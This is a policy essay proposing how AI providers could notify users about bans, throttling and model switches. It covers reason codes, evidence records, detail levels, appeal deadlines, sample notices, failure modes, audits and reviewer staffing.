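A workable notice describes the restriction, gives the real reason in as much detail as the suspected misuse allows, and explains how the user can get the restriction lifted. Legislators, campaigners and researchers have published proposals for parts of this, though few were written with AI companies in mind. A provider could combine these proposals into one scheme, but it would have to make several choices before restricting anyone.

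### Which restrictions need a notice?

The simplest option is to notify users only of suspensions and bans, which do the most damage. Users would then have to discover throttling and model switches themselves, as Codex subscribers did by reading their logs. If a provider instead emailed users about every restriction, including each delayed answer, they would soon stop opening the emails. A provider can avoid both problems by showing a line on the screen for a delay, a blocked request or a model switch, and by sending an email and showing a message at login for anything that affects the whole account.

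It would also be safer to require a notice whenever suspected misuse reduces what a user gets, even if the provider hasn't found a violation. The U.S. Senate's *TERMS Act* (2025), a bill that Ted Cruz introduced with eight other senators, would make online services that require an account notify users before banning, suspending or otherwise limiting them, but only if the company has determined that the user broke its acceptable use policy. OpenAI writes that its safety notices don't by themselves mean it has found a violation, so under the bill it could probably slow down all of a user's requests without notice.

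A notice should stay visible for as long as the restriction lasts. When a request to Anthropic's API falls back to a weaker model, the response contains a marker with the names of both models and the category of the refusal. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send the rest of the conversation straight to the weaker model. Those later answers have no marker, so the developer has to check the model name or the usage record to detect the switch. The developer's customers find out only if the developer tells them.

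A provider might still want to delay telling a user about a restriction, for instance to map a distillation network. It could require a named manager's approval for the delay, limit it to a fixed period, say 14 days, and notify the user when the period ends. Even that could be unlawful in the EU if the DSA covers the service.

### Recording the grounds

If a provider waits to write an explanation until a user asks, it may have changed its detector by then, and its staff may have to guess the reason for the restriction. Waiting could save work, since users appeal only about 3.5% of Anthropic's bans. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a subscriber posting as horiyuko157 says they used OpenAI's Codex only for ordinary web pages and asks which request caused the warning. The reply on the forum suggested an editing program the subscriber had built as one possible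 cause, but said that only a manual review could confirm it and that details of the detection might not be available.

A provider that records its grounds when it decides to restrict a user doesn't have to guess at them later. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes a standard for such records. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see what it does and doesn't establish, work through it again, and challenge it. The record must also be true. One of the paper's automated checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision, because a reader can't distinguish a late explanation from a rationalisation.

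For an AI restriction, the record could contain the restriction and its end date, the reason code, the flagged requests or account events, the detector's version, score and threshold, and the name of any human reviewer. At two kilobytes each, records of all 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 would take up only about 23 gigabytes. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't keep their requests. For them, the record can hold only the time and identifier of each flagged request, which the customer has to match to its own logs.

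The provider also needs a rule for when a reviewer finds a different reason for the restriction. Brandes notes that a US agency defending a decision in court can elaborate on the reason it originally gave but can't add new ones. An AI provider could similarly let reviewers add detail to the code in the notice. If they conclude that the real problem was something else, the provider should send a new notice and restart the appeal.

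### Eight codes

A short public list of reason codes is easier to audit than paragraphs written by a language model about each restriction. The paragraphs would be more specific, but they might not describe what actually drove the decision, and the reasons in them would be harder to count. The provider can add details to a code from the underlying record. The list below is illustrative.

| Code | What the user sees | What only a reviewer sees | Evidence that would help an appeal |
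|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber activity | The flagged requests, their dates and the type of activity | Scores, thresholds and detection rules | A client's written permission, the dates of the contract, bug bounty terms |
| Biological or chemical risk | The subject, for a blocked request; less for an account under serious suspicion | The flagged requests and everything about the detector | A description of the project, a contact at the institution |
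| Fraud or deception | The flagged content and its dates | Links to other accounts, reports from victims | Company registration, consent from the person the user seemed to impersonate |
| Other harmful use | The exact rule and the flagged content | Scores, the names of people who reported it | The context, such as a novel or a research project |
| Automated extraction | The period and the general pattern | Links between accounts, the features that identify the pattern | The purpose of the requests, the software that sent them, a reseller's invoice |
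| Sharing or reselling an account | The period and the rough number of people or devices | How the provider recognises devices and payment cards | A list of staff, travel records |
| Unsupported location | The country and the type of evidence, such as a login or passport | How the provider detects disguised locations | A residence permit, a rental contract |
| Suspected account compromise | The dates and rough locations of unusual logins | The signals that distinguish a thief from the owner | Dates of travel, proof of a changed password |

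The refusal categories in Anthropic's API describe the content of requests, so they can explain a blocked request but not a ban over location or a stolen account. The last three codes also let the provider restrict someone without implying misuse.

The notice should list every reason code that applies, because a user who fixes one problem out of three will still be restricted. If it uses the code "Other harmful use", it should also cite the exact rule, or staff may use that code for everything. If the provider suspects a stolen account, it should write to every contact address the account has had in recent months, since a thief may control the newest one.

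### How much detail?

A reasonable compromise between giving everyone the same detail and deciding case by case is to give each code a default level of detail and let a reviewer lower it for a particular user. The reviewer would record what the notice leaves out and why. A single level for everyone would be simpler, but a level that is safe for suspected work on biological weapons would be useless to a penetration tester. Deciding case by case would be more precise, but no company could do it for millions of bans.

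For most codes, the notice could by default give the flagged requests, the rule and the dates, because the user already knows what they typed. A middle level, suited to extraction and some kinds of fraud, would give the code, the period and a general description. The lowest level would give only the restriction and the appeal route. The break-even calculation for explained denials suggests that naming the subject rarely helps an attacker, even in biology. The lowest level therefore makes sense mainly when a user seems to have disguised the subject, for example by splitting a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts, because naming biology would then confirm that the disguise had failed.

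Some evidence supports the middle level. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models refuse requests, describes earlier experiments in which people found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. In another experiment, people preferred a reply with safe general information to a flat refusal. These results are ratings, so they don't establish that people understood the reason any better.

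The Senate bill has no levels, so a provider would have to identify the specific act behind a restriction and explain how that act broke the policy, even if the provider had imposed the restriction to prevent deaths. Users could also ask the provider to publish their notice on its website. Publication would help journalists and honest users see how the provider applies its rules, but members of a fraud network could also read each other's notices there without having to share them.

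### The way back and the deadlines

A notice should list the steps users can take themselves separately from the appeal. A blocked user might narrow the request, choose another model or apply for trusted access. The owner of a stolen account can change the password. Someone with nothing to fix needs the appeal, a list of useful evidence and a single reference number. The No AI Lockout campaign has asked for much the same: clear reasons, human review, warnings where appropriate, access to data after a ban and a way to regain access.

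OpenAI lists what to include in an appeal: account identifiers, relevant information about the activity, the dates of any suspected break-in and the steps taken to secure the account. This list would help someone with a stolen account or disputed charges, but a penetration tester would have to work out alone what counts as relevant. OpenAI also sends a separate appeal link for each decision, so a user with a warning and a suspension has to pick the right one.

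A provider shouldn't use a restriction that it can't reverse. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for developers, says that when OpenAI is highly confident that an end user has broken its policies, it blocks that person's identifier from its models. OpenAI currently does this for risky biology and chemistry requests, and the page says that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". If 0.5% of 2,000 blocks were mistakes, ten people would stay blocked even after OpenAI agreed that it was wrong.

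The Senate bill would require providers to give seven days' notice before restricting someone. The exceptions cover court orders, federal law and imminent risks of death, serious injury or serious harm to health, but not theft. Someone using a model to write password-stealing software could therefore probably continue for another week. A provider could give advance warning only for problems that do little harm in a week, such as account sharing, and in other cases restrict the user first and explain immediately.

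The deadline for answering an appeal should depend on how long the restriction lasts. OpenAI's limit on its stronger cyber models runs for seven days, so an appeal that took a week would not shorten it. A provider might promise an answer within one working day when it suspends a whole organisation, two days for a temporary limit and seven for a ban. The notice should also include a link for exporting data and the date the link expires.

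### Four sample notices

All the details in these notices are invented. The first is for a penetration tester whose request the provider blocked.

> We blocked your request of 3 March, 14:05 UTC (reference R-2041, code "cyber activity"). Our automated system classed it as large-scale scanning. We allow this work if the systems' owner has agreed to it. You can limit the scan to systems you own, or apply for verified access. This block doesn't count against your account. If you report a mistake, a person will check it within two working days.

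Next is a firm that lost access because of one of its customers.

> We have suspended your organisation's access to our strongest model from 9 May to 16 May (reference R-3310). The reason code is "cyber activity". Between 2 and 8 May, we received 11 requests for code that steals saved passwords, apparently from one of your users. We have attached the request identifiers. Your software doesn't send user identifiers, so we couldn't restrict that person alone. If you find and block them and reply to this email, we will review your access within one working day. Your other models still work.

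An account in a suspected extraction network would get less detail.

> We closed this account on 2 June (reference R-4127) under the reason code "automated extraction". From 20 May to 1 June, its requests fitted a pattern of systematically copying our model's answers. We have withheld the signals we used, and a reviewer has recorded why. If you bought access from a reseller, send us the reseller's name and your invoice. You can appeal until 2 December. A person who didn't make this decision will answer within seven days.

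A person whom the provider suspects of disguising dangerous biological work would learn only that the account is suspended and how to appeal.

> We suspended this account on 4 July (reference R-5086). We can't give further details. You can appeal through the link below and describe your work. A specialist who didn't make this decision will answer by 11 July.

An innocent biologist who received this last notice could do little more than describe a project and wait. The specialist would have to ask questions without revealing the suspicion, so an outside reviewer or an advocate with access to the evidence would matter most here.

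### What real messages already do well

The block message Helton received from Anthropic is better than the first sample in one respect, because the form link, editing shortcut and command for switching models all appeared inside the tool where Helton was working. But it did not say whether the block would count against the account.

OpenAI's `cyber_policy` error is a stable code, so a developer's software can recognise it and respond automatically, which it couldn't do with the prose in the samples. OpenAI also sets an end date by default. A developer would still need to see the flagged requests to find the person responsible.

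OpenAI's biology message includes both the subject and a next step. As a user quotes it in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, it says the company is "especially careful" with biological research and that eligible researchers can apply for Trusted Access. The user complained that the scheme seemed open only to people in the United States. A notice shouldn't offer recourse that the recipient can't use.

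In its notice about switching models, Anthropic admirably admits that flags sometimes happen "with safe, normal conversations", according to a user's copy reproduced in OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point*. The notice also names the replacement model and gives a command for sending feedback, but it explains the cause only as "something in this session".

The most complete message is an approval, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). It lists the kinds of work the company will no longer block by default and gives three examples of work it will still block. It suggests what to check if blocks continue, links to a form for reporting false positives, and ends with a reference number.

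Ban notices are much weaker. The one in No AI Lockout's *Founder Story* doesn't identify the signal, the rule or the conduct behind the ban.

### How a scheme fails

Requiring platforms to fill in a field doesn't guarantee that they explain their decisions. Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons from 25 platforms in the EU's public database. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", the French word for "empty". The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked, but the results show that catch-all wording can survive a legal duty to be specific. Similarly, in *Appeal Regarding False Positive ToS Flag on Developer Account*, a developer received only "Service disabled for violation of Terms of Service" from Google and guessed that frequent changes of internet address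 were the cause.

| Failure | How it shows | What an auditor can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-all codes | One code covers most notices, or thousands of notices have identical details | Share of notices per code; share that contain a date or a flagged request |
| Reasons written after the event | The appeal reply gives a different reason from the notice | Delay between restriction and record; share of appeals in which the code changes |
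| Lost notices | Users ask support why they can't log in | Share of restricted users who open the notice within a week |
| Appeals decided by the same detector | Rejections arrive within minutes, and almost nobody wins | Overturns per code; how often a second reviewer disagrees |

Spam filters can catch emailed notices. OpenAI's *Oops! You do not have an account* advises people who can't log in to check their spam folder for a message. The login error could contain the code, the reference number and the appeal link. In *Account Deactivated*, a forum post about a closure in July 2026, a user quotes an error that describes the account only as "deleted or deactivated".

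Records can also be false. Brandes wrote a record that described a disputed decision as unanimous, and it passed every automated check. The paper cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues falsifying records. One described staff changing records in bulk before an audit and changing them back afterwards. A provider could give its auditor a daily digital fingerprint of the records, which would reveal any later change. This wouldn't expose a record that was false from the start, so the auditor would also need the detector's own logs.

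Appeals need the most attention, because an accurate notice doesn't help much if nobody reads the user's reply. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, lists wrongful bans and the lack of human support as separate harms. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* proposes a trusted programme that would give activists and journalists priority for human review, and also warns that ordinary users lack due process. An AI provider that gave similar priority could report its deadlines for everyone else separately, so that faster reviews for some users didn't hide longer waits for others.

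### Audits and workload

The Senate bill would require the provider to report each year how many restrictions it imposed under each provision of the policy, along with the total numbers of appeals and reversals. But it wouldn't require the provider to break down reversals by provision, which would best help locate a faulty rule. Even with that breakdown, an overturn rate near zero could mean either that the detector is accurate or that the reviewers approve whatever it decided.

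An auditor can distinguish these two explanations with test accounts. The auditor could hire security professionals to do authorised work on 200 ordinary accounts, without telling the staff who handle appeals. The auditor would record how many accounts the provider restricted, whether each notice arrived with the right code, and how many appeals succeeded when the tester sent proof of permission. To check whether the reasons are true, the auditor could compare a random sample of notices with the detector's logs. If none of 300 sampled notices gave a false reason, the share of false reasons among all notices would probably be below 1%.

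Review is the main running cost. The earlier estimate of about 70 reviewers for Anthropic's appeals allowed ten minutes per appeal. If instead 70% of appeals take five minutes, 25% take 20 minutes and 5% take 90 minutes, the average is 13 minutes. With about 940 working hours per reviewer in half a year, Anthropic's published volumes would require the following numbers of reviewers.

| Volume | Appeals in six months | Hours | Reviewers |
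|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 52,000 | 11,000 | 12 |
| Early 2026 | 398,000 | 86,000 | 92 |
| Early 2026, if better notices doubled the number of appeals | 796,000 | 172,000 | 183 |

Better notices might instead reduce appeals, because some people would accept the reason or fix the problem themselves. Either way, the speed of the increase is a bigger difficulty than the total number of appeals. A provider with 12 reviewers in December would have needed 92 by the spring, and would have missed its deadlines long before it had trained the new reviewers.

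A provider can limit this by estimating appeals before it turns on a new detection rule. If the rule would ban a million accounts in a month and 3.5% of the users appealed, reviewers would face 35,000 appeals, or about 7,600 hours of work. The provider could first apply the rule to 10,000 accounts, which should produce about 350 appeals, enough to reveal a badly faulty rule before it reached the other 990,000.
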